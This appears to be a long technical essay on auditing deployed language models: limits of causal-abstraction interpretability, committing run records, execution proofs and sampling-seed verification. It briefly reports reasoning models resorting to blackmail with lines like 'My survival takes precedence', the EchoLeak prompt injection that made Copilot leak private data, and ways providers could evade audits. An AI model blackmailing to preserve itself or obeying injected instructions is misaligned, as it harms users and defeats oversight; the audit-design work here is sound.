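In the stricter version of the definition, each variable has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap. Networks often spread information across many neurons, so later work loosened this requirement. In the looser version, the analyst first applies a reversible function φ, called the alignment map, to all the activations in a layer, and then gives each variable its own block of the output.

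To test an alignment, the analyst runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. The block for some variable *v* in the base run is replaced with the block from the source run, and the analyst then converts the result back into activations:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \phi^{-1}\big(\,[\,\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}})_{v},\ \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\,]\,\big)$$

The network then finishes its run from **h**′. Making the same replacement in the algorithm gives a predicted output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches this prediction. Researchers normally take a score of 100% as strong evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

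The definition puts no limit on how complicated φ may be. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, when the interventions use values that real inputs can produce. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never give the same activations.
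- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, φ can work like a huge lookup table because a layer's activations identify the input exactly. It finds which input produced the activations, computes the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input, and writes them into the assigned blocks. After the analyst replaces a block, the reverse map only has to find activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output, and the third assumption guarantees that they exist. So φ performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

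Our small network shows why the second assumption matters. Its hidden layer is the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it doesn't record which input was 1. An algorithm can compute exclusive-or by first storing *a*, then outputting *b* if *a* is 0 and the opposite of *b* if *a* is 1. No φ can align this algorithm with the hidden layer, because the same activations would have to map to a stored value of both 0 and 1. Large language models are less likely to exclude algorithms in this way. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep their inputs distinct in every layer, although this assumes exact real-number arithmetic, which no computer uses. They also acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in theory.

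### How flexible maps did in practice

Proving that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps. In one task, a small three-layer network received four vectors and had to judge whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. It was right more than 99% of the time. Two of the candidate algorithms computed one or both equalities as an intermediate step.

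With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the scores for these two algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier researchers had also found. This drop suggests that the network computes the equalities early on and no longer represents them by the end. With a more flexible non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

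They then tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm found the order of the names and used it to pick one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the algorithm could also be aligned with the smaller models. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to get the answers right around step 3,000.

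I would not conclude from this that alignment scores are worthless.

In the equality task, one algorithm that stored the whole first vector stayed at around 50% with every map, about the same as guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. In the names task, they also trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and it failed on the new names. An auditor who receives a high alignment score should therefore ask whether the test cases differed from the training cases in a way that matters. For the painkiller reply, that could mean fitting the map on conversations about homework and testing it on conversations where a child mentions a birthday party.

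### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response is to rule out the flexible maps. Most work in the field already uses linear maps, and the theorem does not apply to them. The linear map also behaved as a good measure should in the Pythia experiment, where its score rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

Restricting the analysis to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found concepts stored in other ways, which a linear map could miss. An analyst also can't test the hypothesis with a method that assumes it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear interpretation of their Pythia results but admit that they can't justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than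 the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

Requiring a linear description doesn't settle the count-or-any question either. In the small network, *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so it is 1 exactly when at least one input is 1. One analyst can describe the hidden layer by *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, which give "count" and "both", and another by *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, which give "any" and "both". Both descriptions are linear and preserve all the information in the layer. Allowing only rotations and reflections would exclude the second pair, but the analyst would then need a reason to think that a network's variables lie at right angles.

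### Counting the explanations of a small network

Multiple explanations also occur with much simpler maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to list all its possible circuits, and they looked for explanations in two ways.

They first ran each possible circuit in the network on its own, with everything else removed, and found 85 that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total. Then they started from two algorithms that build exclusive-or out of simpler gates and searched the network for places where each could be located. They found 159 mappings with a perfect interchange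 score, including some for each algorithm. The 45,543 circuit interpretations exclude variants that only swap 0 and 1, so counting those would raise the total.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping when the search started from algorithms, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search in these larger experiments skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

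These totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree, because circuits that differ by only one connection are counted separately. More importantly, a circuit that can compute exclusive-or on its own may not be what computes it in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out.

It is unclear how far the result applies to language models, which are much larger and do many things at once. Training a network on several logic gates together reduced the number of valid explanations, but adding gates beyond about four made no significant difference. This might mean that a network has fewer possible explanations when it has more tasks to do. But a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone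 who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why, which seems fair when the claim is about what a particular model did to a particular user.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

The Pythia results give some support for picking the simplest of the many candidates. An eight-layer map could align the algorithm with a random network, but one- and two-layer maps could do so only later in training. We can therefore learn something about the model from how complex a map it needs, even when the best achievable score is uninformative.

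To choose an interpretation by simplicity, an analyst needs a measure of complexity and a rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who train probes have argued over this for years without agreeing. Some control for how much a probe can memorise, and others measure how long a description it needs. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting an entirely different account. In our small network, it isn't clear which account is simpler, because "count" needs a variable with three values, while "any" needs only two but has to treat 1 and 2 as the same.

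Choosing the simplest interpretation also assumes that training tends to produce simple mechanisms. That may often be true, but an auditor investigating an incident may have a case where the model did something odd.

### Asking only for prediction or control

A less strict reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar dispute, in which critics of a popular alignment method argued that its interventions could activate pathways that are normally inactive, and so misrepresent how the model works. Its defenders answered, among other things, that people can still use the resulting explanations to predict and change the model's behaviour.

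"Count" and "any" predict the same output for all four inputs, so somebody who only needs to predict *y* can use either. The choice matters more when explanations agree on the cases tested so far but disagree elsewhere. For example, "the model detects children" and "the model reacts to the word homework" both predict the painkiller reply, but they differ on other conversations. Anyone who claims to predict the model's behaviour therefore has to state which conversations the claim covers.

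If several incompatible explanations predict equally well, their success can't support the provider's original claim that the model recognised a child. The provider could still claim that the model tells users who appear to be under 16 to ask a parent before taking painkillers, and the auditor could check that with new conversations.

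## Committing everything that entered the computation

New conversations test the provider's claim only if they reach the model in the same form as the original conversation. Suppose the service adds a hidden instruction to the start of every chat, telling the model to send all questions about medicines to a parent or doctor. An auditor who asks the model the painkiller question without that instruction might be given a dose, while a 50-year-old using the live service might be told to ask a parent. Neither answer would be much evidence about whether the model detects children.

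The activations have the same problem. "Entry 1,412 of the residual stream at layer 20, at the last token of the user's message" has no definite value until we fix the weights and every token up to that point, including tokens the user never saw. The run record is everything, other than the weights, that determined the run. It includes the sampling seed and the numerical settings, which raise separate difficulties. For each of the other items, the table gives an example of what it could have contained in the painkiller case and the mistake an analyst could make without it.

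| Item | What it might have contained | False interpretation if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| User's text | an earlier line, "I'm 12" | the model inferred the user's age from "homework" |
| System prompt | "Send all questions about medicines to a parent or doctor" | training gave the model a habit of protecting children |
| Chat template | a default instruction that nobody typed | the model answers like this in any setting |
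| Token sequence | "homework" split into two tokens | the number at a given position belongs to the whole word |
| Retrieved documents | a leaflet that advises asking a parent | the model weighed the risk itself |
| Tool results | an account lookup that returned "age: 12" | the model recognised a child's writing style |
| Earlier turns and cached state | the user's age, given the day before | the model guessed the age from this message |
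| Adapter (a small set of extra weights) | training for a family version of the service | the base model has this trait |
| Steering vector | a push towards caution in one layer | the conversation raised the activation |
| Change to output scores | a bonus for the token "parent" | the network's layers favoured this advice |

### The same weights with different surroundings

A system prompt is text that the operator places at the start of a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the user doesn't write or see it, and that some providers add higher-level instructions they may not reveal even to the customer configuring the service.

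In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Somebody who saw only the outputs could easily have blamed the training. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made in the early hours of 14 May according to The Decoder (2025). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes xAI's statement that the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". This explanation is probably correct, but it rests on xAI's own account.

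A more complicated case followed in spring 2026, when users complained that the programming assistant Claude Code had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. It reversed this on 7 April.
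- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the line four days later.

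The programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented that the models were not to blame, although he was relying on Anthropic's post. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and finding the cause of the reasoning bug took over a week. An interpretability researcher would have wasted their time searching the weights for a damaged memory mechanism, because the earlier reasoning was no longer in the model's input.

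The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, and it sometimes also adds text. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the templates for two families of open models. The Dream-7B template inserts the system message "You are a helpful assistant", while the LLaDA-8B template inserts no system message.

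Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, measured how much a template can matter. He asked eight open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, questions that invite them to talk about themselves. With the template, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" and 1% contained language such as "I feel". Without it, the same weights gave 36% and 15%. I think Maczan overstates this result when he concludes that what models say about themselves is not a fact about them. The weights matter too, since the base versions of these models, from before instruction training, gave disclaimers in only 12% of answers without a template. Still, anyone who quotes a model's description of itself should say which template was used.

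Even the exact text, including the template, doesn't fully determine the model's input, because the model receives tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that "cat" can be a single token or several shorter ones, and that the number of ways to split a text grows exponentially with its length. A standard tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but the model produced its own earlier replies token by token and may have split a word differently. If the server stores a reply as text and tokenizes it again on the next turn, the token sequence can change even though the text stays the same. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) notes that different token sequences for the same string lead to different internal trajectories. An auditor who wants the activation at "the last token" therefore needs the token IDs.

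Retrieved documents can carry instructions from outsiders. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read the user's email. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions that made the model reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues write that the public advisories leave out what an investigator would need to explain why the model complied, such as the email as the system ingested it and the intermediate prompts. Without the email in the record, an analyst might conclude that the model was inclined to leak data.

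Steering vectors leave no text behind at all. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives the operation as

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where *h* is the residual stream at some layer and token, *v* is a vector associated with a concept, and α is the strength. Suppose entry 1,412 would have been 1.3, and the server adds a vector with 3 in that place at strength 2. The entry becomes 7.3. The provider's value claim is then true, but the conversation accounts for only 1.3 of it.

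Maczan also found that a steering vector can replace a template. In three of the models, he computed the vector by subtracting the average activation at other times from the average during disclaimers. Adding it at strength 2, with no template, raised the disclaimer rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 33% to 53%, close to the 52% that the template alone produces. A random vector of the same length had little effect on the rate in two of the models. In the third, Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered the rate by 25 percentage points, which Maczan cannot explain, so I would put less weight on that model.

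### Why outputs cannot locate the source

All of these items affect the next-token probabilities. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves in a few lines that someone who sees only those probabilities, or text sampled from them, cannot tell where the probabilities came from.

Let *P*(*w*) be the probability that the network gives to token *w* after some fixed text. The network computes a score *z*(*w*) for each token, and *P*(*w*) is proportional to *e*<sup>*z*(*w*)</sup>. Let *Q* be any other distribution that uses only tokens to which *P* gives some probability. The operator now adds to each score

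$$s(w) = \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

The new probability of *w* is proportional to

$$P(w)\, e^{s(w)} = P(w) \cdot \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w).$$

Since *Q* already sums to one, the service now samples from exactly *Q*. A different network that produces *Q* without any change to its scores would look the same from outside.

Suppose the reply about painkillers can begin with only two tokens, "Ask" (as in "Ask a parent") or "Take" (as in "Take two tablets"), and the operator wants it to begin with "Ask" nine times out of ten.

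| | "Ask" | "Take" |
|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 0 | 1.386 |
| Probability from the network | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Change to the score | +1.504 | −2.079 |
| New score | 1.504 | −0.693 |
| Probability the user faces | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The changes to the "Ask" and "Take" scores are log(0.9/0.2) and log(0.1/0.8). A second provider might have trained a cautious network that produces the final scores, 1.504 and −0.693, directly. An auditor who sends the question to either service a thousand times will see "Ask" about 900 times. An interpretability researcher who concludes that the first service's network favors caution would be wrong, because that network's own scores make "Take" four times as likely as "Ask".

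The condition on *Q* excludes very little. With finite scores, every token gets some probability, so an operator can reach almost any *Q*. To give a token a probability of exactly zero, the operator has to ban it, because zero has no logarithm. The proof covers one fixed text, but the operator can repeat the change at every token. The argument is weaker on the rival network. Camargo assumes that some network gives *Q*, which is easy to accept for one question but harder for millions at once. In practice, an auditor who asks a wide range of questions might find the crude score change implausible before they can rule it out.

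Camargo calls the result deliberately simple and says it shows what is feasible, rather than what any provider does. He lists ways to narrow down the possibilities, including timing measurements, controlled comparisons and privileged access. His argument extends informally to hidden prompts, retrieved text and steering vectors, since their effects on the output can overlap too.

### What committed weights add

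A commitment to the weights, together with an execution proof, rules out the rival network. If the auditor can also run the committed weights, they can find that the network gives "Ask" 0.2 after the user's message, so something else must have produced the 0.9. It could have been the score change, a hidden instruction, a leaflet or a steering vector.

An auditor who can't run the weights doesn't know whether the committed network is the 0.2 one or the 0.9 one.

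An adapter could be counted as part of the weights or part of the run record, so the auditor has to ask whether the commitment includes it. Instructions in a prompt can also be moved into the weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) fits a patch to a model's weights so that the model processes the same tokens without an instruction as closely as possible to how it would with the instruction. A provider that wanted to hide the instruction "send all questions about medicines to a parent" could build it into the weights and commit to an empty system prompt.

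Some execution proofs cover more of the run record than others. The statement in Solberg's system contains the weight commitment, the prompt as a list of tokens, the output, a random number from the client and a decoding policy, which sets the temperature, the maximum length and the stop tokens. The output must follow from the committed model's own scores, so a valid proof rules out a steering vector or a score bonus for "parent". The auditor still has to work out which of the prompt's tokens came from the user and which came from the operator, a search engine or an earlier chat.

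### Tying the record to the run

An ordinary log of these items has the weakness that the provider can edit it after a complaint. A commitment fixes this by hashing each item and signing the hashes together with the output. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give a worked design. They wanted several parties to be able to question a language model about each other's confidential documents, so the model runs in protected hardware and issues signed evidence, with three signatures for each answer:

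$$\sigma_{M} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(h(\text{weights})\big)$$
$$\sigma_{\text{in}} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(h(x)\big)$$
$$\sigma_{\text{inf}} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(h(\pi,\ \sigma_{\text{in}},\ \sigma_{M},\ y)\big)$$

Here *h* is a hash function, *x* is a party's private input, π is the system prompt and *y* is the output. The weights include any adapter. Every signature also covers a label for its type and, as in Bicakci's design, a fresh number from the checker. The input attestation σ<sub>in</sub> fixes what the party submitted. The inference attestation σ<sub>inf</sub> contains the other two signatures, so it becomes invalid if anyone changes the weights or the input afterwards.

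In the painkiller case, the provider would hand over the conversation and the system prompt, and the auditor would hash them and compare the results with the committed hashes. If the provider had removed "send all questions about medicines to a parent" from its copy, the hashes wouldn't match.

Committing to everything that entered the computation adds little computing time. Hashing the weights of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute and was done only once, at startup. In one of the three applications that Duddu and He tested, measuring and signing with the hardware's own key added 0.07% to 0.13% to the computing time.

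Duddu and He's design also shows that the answer a user sees can come from a different model than the one an interpreter is studying. A second language model checks each output for confidential material. If it finds any, it rewrites the text, and the user sees only the rewrite. Duddu and He sign the check and the rewrite separately. An auditor who missed those signatures could search the main model's activations for the explanation of a sentence that the second model wrote.

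The inference attestation omits several things that matter for interpretability. Its formula does not include the seed, the sampling settings, any steering vector or any change to the scores. It covers the system prompt and the inputs, but not the assembled token sequence. The hardware's basic attestation includes a hash of the program, so it would cover a steering vector written into the program, but it might not cover one that the program loads from a separate file while running.

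Camargo proposes a signed record that fills some of these gaps. It contains hashes of the weights, the runtime policy, the sampling configuration and the serving code, along with a time. He also sketches a manifest that adds hashes of the system prompt, the retrieval set-up and the activation changes. Both describe a deployment, though, and neither contains what a particular user typed or received. An auditor of one past run needs both kinds of information, and for turn *n* of a conversation they could go into one signed hash:

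$$r_n = h\big(r_{n-1},\ h(W),\ h(\text{sources}_n),\ h(\text{tokens}_n),\ h(\text{changes}_n),\ h(\text{sampling}_n),\ h(y_n)\big)$$

The sources are the user's text, the system prompt, the template, the documents and the tool results. Each needs its own hash so that the provider can later reveal one without the rest. Documents and tool results should be recorded as the text the system received, because a web page or an account entry may have changed by the time anybody checks it. The record should also include any changes made to the computation through steering vectors or score adjustments. If there were none, it should contain "none", since a missing field could mean that nobody recorded them.

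Including *r*<sub>*n*−1</sub> chains the turns, so the provider can't drop or reorder one later. Camargo suggests a similar tamper-evident log for changes to the policies, and AEX does something like it within a streamed reply. But a chain of turns would not have revealed the Claude Code bug, because every turn took place in order and the software removed earlier reasoning before it called the model. With the hash of the token sequence, the auditor can see that the reasoning is missing from what the model received.

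The record may also need to cover cached state. Servers usually keep some intermediate values from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If those values came from the recorded tokens and the committed weights, the auditor can recompute them and the record needs nothing extra. But if the server computed them before switching on an adapter, for example, the tokens and the new weights no longer determine them. The record should then contain a hash of the cached values or a description of how the server made them.

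### Disclosing the prompt or hiding it

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that after the Grok incident, xAI said it would publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Publishing a prompt lets anyone read it, but showing that a particular conversation used the published version requires a matching hash in the run record.

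Many providers will not want to publish their system prompts. For a private prompt, Duddu and He assume that the owner publishes a commitment, and others can check the hash in each attestation against it. This establishes consistency, so the auditor can confirm that the painkiller chat used the registered prompt, or that the prompt changed the day before the complaint.

A commitment to the prompt isn't enough to interpret the model's reply. Suppose the model told a user to ask a parent. The registered prompt might be "Be brief and polite". It might be "If the user seems to be under 16, tell them to ask a parent", in which case the model may well have estimated the user's age, but on instruction. Or it might tell the model to send everybody to a parent, in which case the reply is no evidence that the model considered age at all. In the record, all three prompts would appear as meaningless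 strings of the same length. The auditor can't choose between these explanations until somebody opens the commitment by handing over the prompt. The provider can do that under a confidentiality agreement, without showing the text to the public.

A plain hash can also reveal a private value that is easy to guess. If a tool returned "age: 12", anybody could hash the same phrase with every age from 0 to 120 and find the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string, called a salt, before hashing and to reveal it only when the commitment is opened. Duddu and He write that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the values, but their formula for the input attestation has no salt. They do mention salted hashes for batches of requests.

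The provider also has to keep the data. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing. If a regulator asks for the data in the third month, the hash may still exist but the data it commits to may have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it when an investigation looks likely. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it depends on someone complaining before the initial period ends.

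### Committing before or after the run

A provider can commit to the system prompt, template, adapters, steering vectors and score changes before serving any users, much as FlashProve-Next commits to the weights at publication. The provider can't commit to the user's text, retrieved documents and tool results in advance, but it can hash them as they arrive and return the hashes in a signed record with the reply.

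A commitment made after a complaint is much weaker. By then the provider knows which reply it has to explain, and it can look for an innocent record that leads to the same words. This may be easy for a short reply such as "Ask a parent first", which could follow from dozens of system prompts, and easier still if the provider can choose the seed. An execution proof for the invented record would still be valid. Similarly, *Seal, Then Sample* states that a proof of a later replay in its reference arithmetic is not evidence that the earlier run on ordinary software took place.

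A server can commit to a computation when it answers and prove something about it later. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server records the output scores at each token, returns a commitment to them with the answer, and proves something about them only if an audit selects that answer. The server stores about 1 kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models, and may delete the data if no one requests an audit before a deadline. The commitment makes it much harder for the server to pass off an invented system prompt, because that prompt would have to reproduce the scores at every token as well as the words.

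### How an omission shows

If the record leaves something out, a replay from it will usually not match. *TOPLOC* (2025) tested this with three system prompts that the checker didn't know about. One instructed the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health, another to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, and the third to praise tacos. In TOPLOC, the provider supplies a compact fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the final layer, and the checker reruns the model on the same text and compares. The test rejects the run if more than 38 of these values differ in their exponent, roughly their order of magnitude. For all three prompts, even the closest match had more than 38 such differences.

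The omissions in that test were whole instructions that shape the answer, so the result may not hold for subtler omissions. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantized weights. The auditor also has to allow for rounding differences in honest runs.

An auditor also can't tell from a mismatch what is missing. Camargo lists the possible causes: another version of the weights, further training, a system prompt, retrieved text, a steering vector or the sampling settings. The auditor can ask the provider for the missing item and replay the computation with it included. If the activations then match, the item probably accounts for the difference. The evidence is much stronger if the provider committed to the item before the run.

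A change to the output scores would pass TOPLOC's check. The change happens after the final layer, and the checker reruns the model on the tokens the user received, so the activations match whether or not the operator gave "parent" a bonus. As Karvonen and colleagues note more generally, matching activations show that a forward pass over this text produces these values, but not that the model's sampling procedure chose the text. To detect the bonus, the checker has to repeat the choice of each token from the unmodified scores, which requires the seed to be in the record.

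## Recording the sampling seed

To reproduce the choice of a token, a checker needs the scores, the sampling rule and the random numbers it used. The checker can get the scores by rerunning the network with the committed weights. The random numbers, which can change the reply, come from outside the network.

### How scores become a token

If token *i* has score ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is proportional to *e*<sup>ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*</sup>. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring token more likely, and at temperature 0 the sampler always picks it. Many services also truncate the list of candidates before drawing a token. Top-k keeps the *k* highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

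Suppose the painkiller reply can begin with token A, "Take", or token B, "Ask", and that this time nobody has changed the scores. The network gives A 2.0 and B 1.5. At temperature 1,

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{1.5}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 4.48} \approx 0.62,$$

which leaves about 0.38 for B.

The common method described earlier, which adds seeded noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total, is called Gumbel-max. For each candidate token, the sampler generates a number *u* between 0 and 1, converts it into noise *g* = −log(−log *u*), multiplies *g* by the temperature, and adds the result to the token's score.

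| Token | Score | Noise, run 1 | Total, run 1 | Noise, run 2 | Total, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "Take" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.8 | **2.8** |
| B, "Ask" | 1.5 | 0.9 | **2.4** | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The method selects B whenever B's noise exceeds A's by more than 0.5. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws exceeds *d* with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*d*</sup>), which is 0.38 for *d* = 0.5, so the method reproduces the probabilities above.

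The network scored A higher than B in both runs, so it is false to say that it preferred B in run 1, even though B was the output. Its activations up to that point were also the same in both runs, so they can't explain why one run gave "Ask" and the other "Take". An explanation of B has to mention that the network gave it a 38% chance and that the draw then favoured it by 0.8. If the network had scored B at 6.5, the draw would hardly matter, because B would be chosen about 99% of the time.

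The output also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature 0.5, the noise in run 1 counts for half as much, and the sampler picks A, which scores 2.05 to B's 1.95. With top-p at 0.6, the sampler can never draw B, because A's 62% probability already exceeds the threshold.

### How a chance draw can look like a plan

The token that the sampler draws becomes part of the input to every later pass. After "Ask", the network may well continue with "a parent before you take anything, because the right dose depends on your age", though it might have given a dose if the sampler had drawn "Take". Strong signals for parents and age in the activations during those later words may only reflect the fact that the network is continuing a sentence that began with "Ask". An analyst who doesn't account for the draw might take them as evidence that the model had been working towards a warning for a child.

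The sampling seed doesn't affect the activations at the last token of the user's message, because the network computes them before it samples the first token of the reply. The provider's value of 7.3 at layer 20 is therefore the same in both runs, which makes it better evidence about recognition than any value from the middle of the reply.

Long replies nearly always contain some tokens that were not the most probable at their step. If the most probable token had a 98% chance of being sampled at every step, a 200-token reply would still include four less probable tokens on average, and only about 2% of replies would include none.

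A model may also give the same advice whichever word comes first. An answer that opens with "Take", for example, could continue "Take nothing until you have asked a parent". An analyst can test for this by replacing part of the text and letting the model continue many times. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, in a scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail. For each model, the researchers took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail and regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence.

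Some of these transcripts contained lines that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These were the easiest kind of sentence to remove. Their content stopped coming back after about one to four resamplings, and removing it barely changed the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Someone who read only one transcript could easily have mistaken the line about survival for the reason for the outcome.

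Macar and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job candidates. On eight prompts they chose because its answers varied, the model said yes 46% of the time on average. If the model turned down a candidate in one of those runs, the random draw would be a large part of the reason.

### Checking a text against its seed

Token-DiFR is the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose for checking whether a text follows from a model and a seed. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position at once. It then regenerates the noise from the seed and works out which token it would have picked at each position. If the provider returned token *t*\* and the checker would have picked *t̂*, the gap between them is

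$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

The gap is zero when the tokens match. If a provider returned "Ask" in run 2 of the example, the gap would be 2.8 − 1.7 = 1.1. The checker caps very large gaps and assigns a capped value to any token that truncation should have excluded. It averages the results over many tokens and compares that average with averages from honest runs on various hardware.

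The tests used 2,000 prompts and three open models, with temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. The table shows the share of tokens on which the provider and the checker agreed.

| Model | Honest run, same seed | 4-bit weights, same seed | Correct weights, wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 92% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95–100% | 93% | 85% |

The headline figure of over 98% therefore holds for the two smaller models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share fell to 95% when the provider and the checker ran different inference software.

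The last column shows that most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the network usually assigns a high probability to one token. The other 15% to 24% changed with the seed, so an explanation of the text that attributes every token to the network alone would be wrong about many of them.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. This means that a random batch from the quantized model has a larger average gap than a random batch from an honest run more than 99.9% of the time. Smaller deviations need more text. Detecting an attention cache stored in 8 bits at a similar level took about 3,000 tokens. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was still hard to detect after 10,000 tokens (AUC 0.77), although Karvonen and colleagues report that giving more weight to rare large gaps helps.

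With a single token, the AUC for 4-bit weights is 0.53, barely better than guessing. A good result for a batch is therefore weak evidence about one decisive word, so the auditor should look at the gap for that word. In honest runs of the two 8-billion-parameter models, 99.9% of the measured gaps were 0.23 or less. A gap of 1.1 at "Ask" would be suspicious, though an honest run could occasionally produce one.

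### Reconstructable text and generated text

Suppose a member of the provider's staff typed the reply "Ask a parent first", and the provider then ran the model over the conversation including that reply. The forward pass would be genuine and anyone could replay it, so an activation fingerprint like TOPLOC's would match. Karvonen and colleagues say that such a fingerprint proves "reconstructability", meaning that the text and its activations are consistent, rather than "generation authenticity".

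A value claim about this pass would still be true. The activations did occur while the network processed the reply, but it would be a mistake to infer that they led to the reply, because somebody else wrote it.

Token-DiFR is a stricter test because the text also has to match the draws. If the staff member's sentence includes a word that the sampler wouldn't have picked, the gap at that word is greater than zero. But the test only works if the provider couldn't have chosen the seed to fit the sentence.

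### Who should choose the seed

A provider that picks its own seeds can try one after another until the reply begins with "Ask". At a probability of 38%, this takes between two and three attempts on average. An execution proof for the successful attempt would be valid, and the seed would look as random as any other.

The provider can't get whatever text it likes by trying different seeds. In the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B that Karvonen and colleagues report, the average negative log-probability of a token was about 0.27. At that average, a particular 200-token reply has a probability of roughly *e*<sup>−54</sup>, so finding a seed that produces it would take about 10<sup>23</sup> attempts. But a provider with something to hide rarely needs exact wording, and any reply that tells the user to ask a parent would be enough.

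Solberg takes the choice away from the provider by deriving the seed from the client's random number *n*:

$$r = h\big(n,\ \mathrm{Com}(W),\ h(x),\ \text{policy}\big),$$

where *x* is the prompt. The proof then covers the draw at every generated token. Solberg notes that the server could still refuse requests until a client's number gives a seed it likes. He suggests that clients count refusals, or send their numbers only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer.

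A user could also manipulate the seed. Because the system is meant for models with public weights, they could try seeds on their own computer until the model recommends a dangerous dose, then send that seed to the service and complain.

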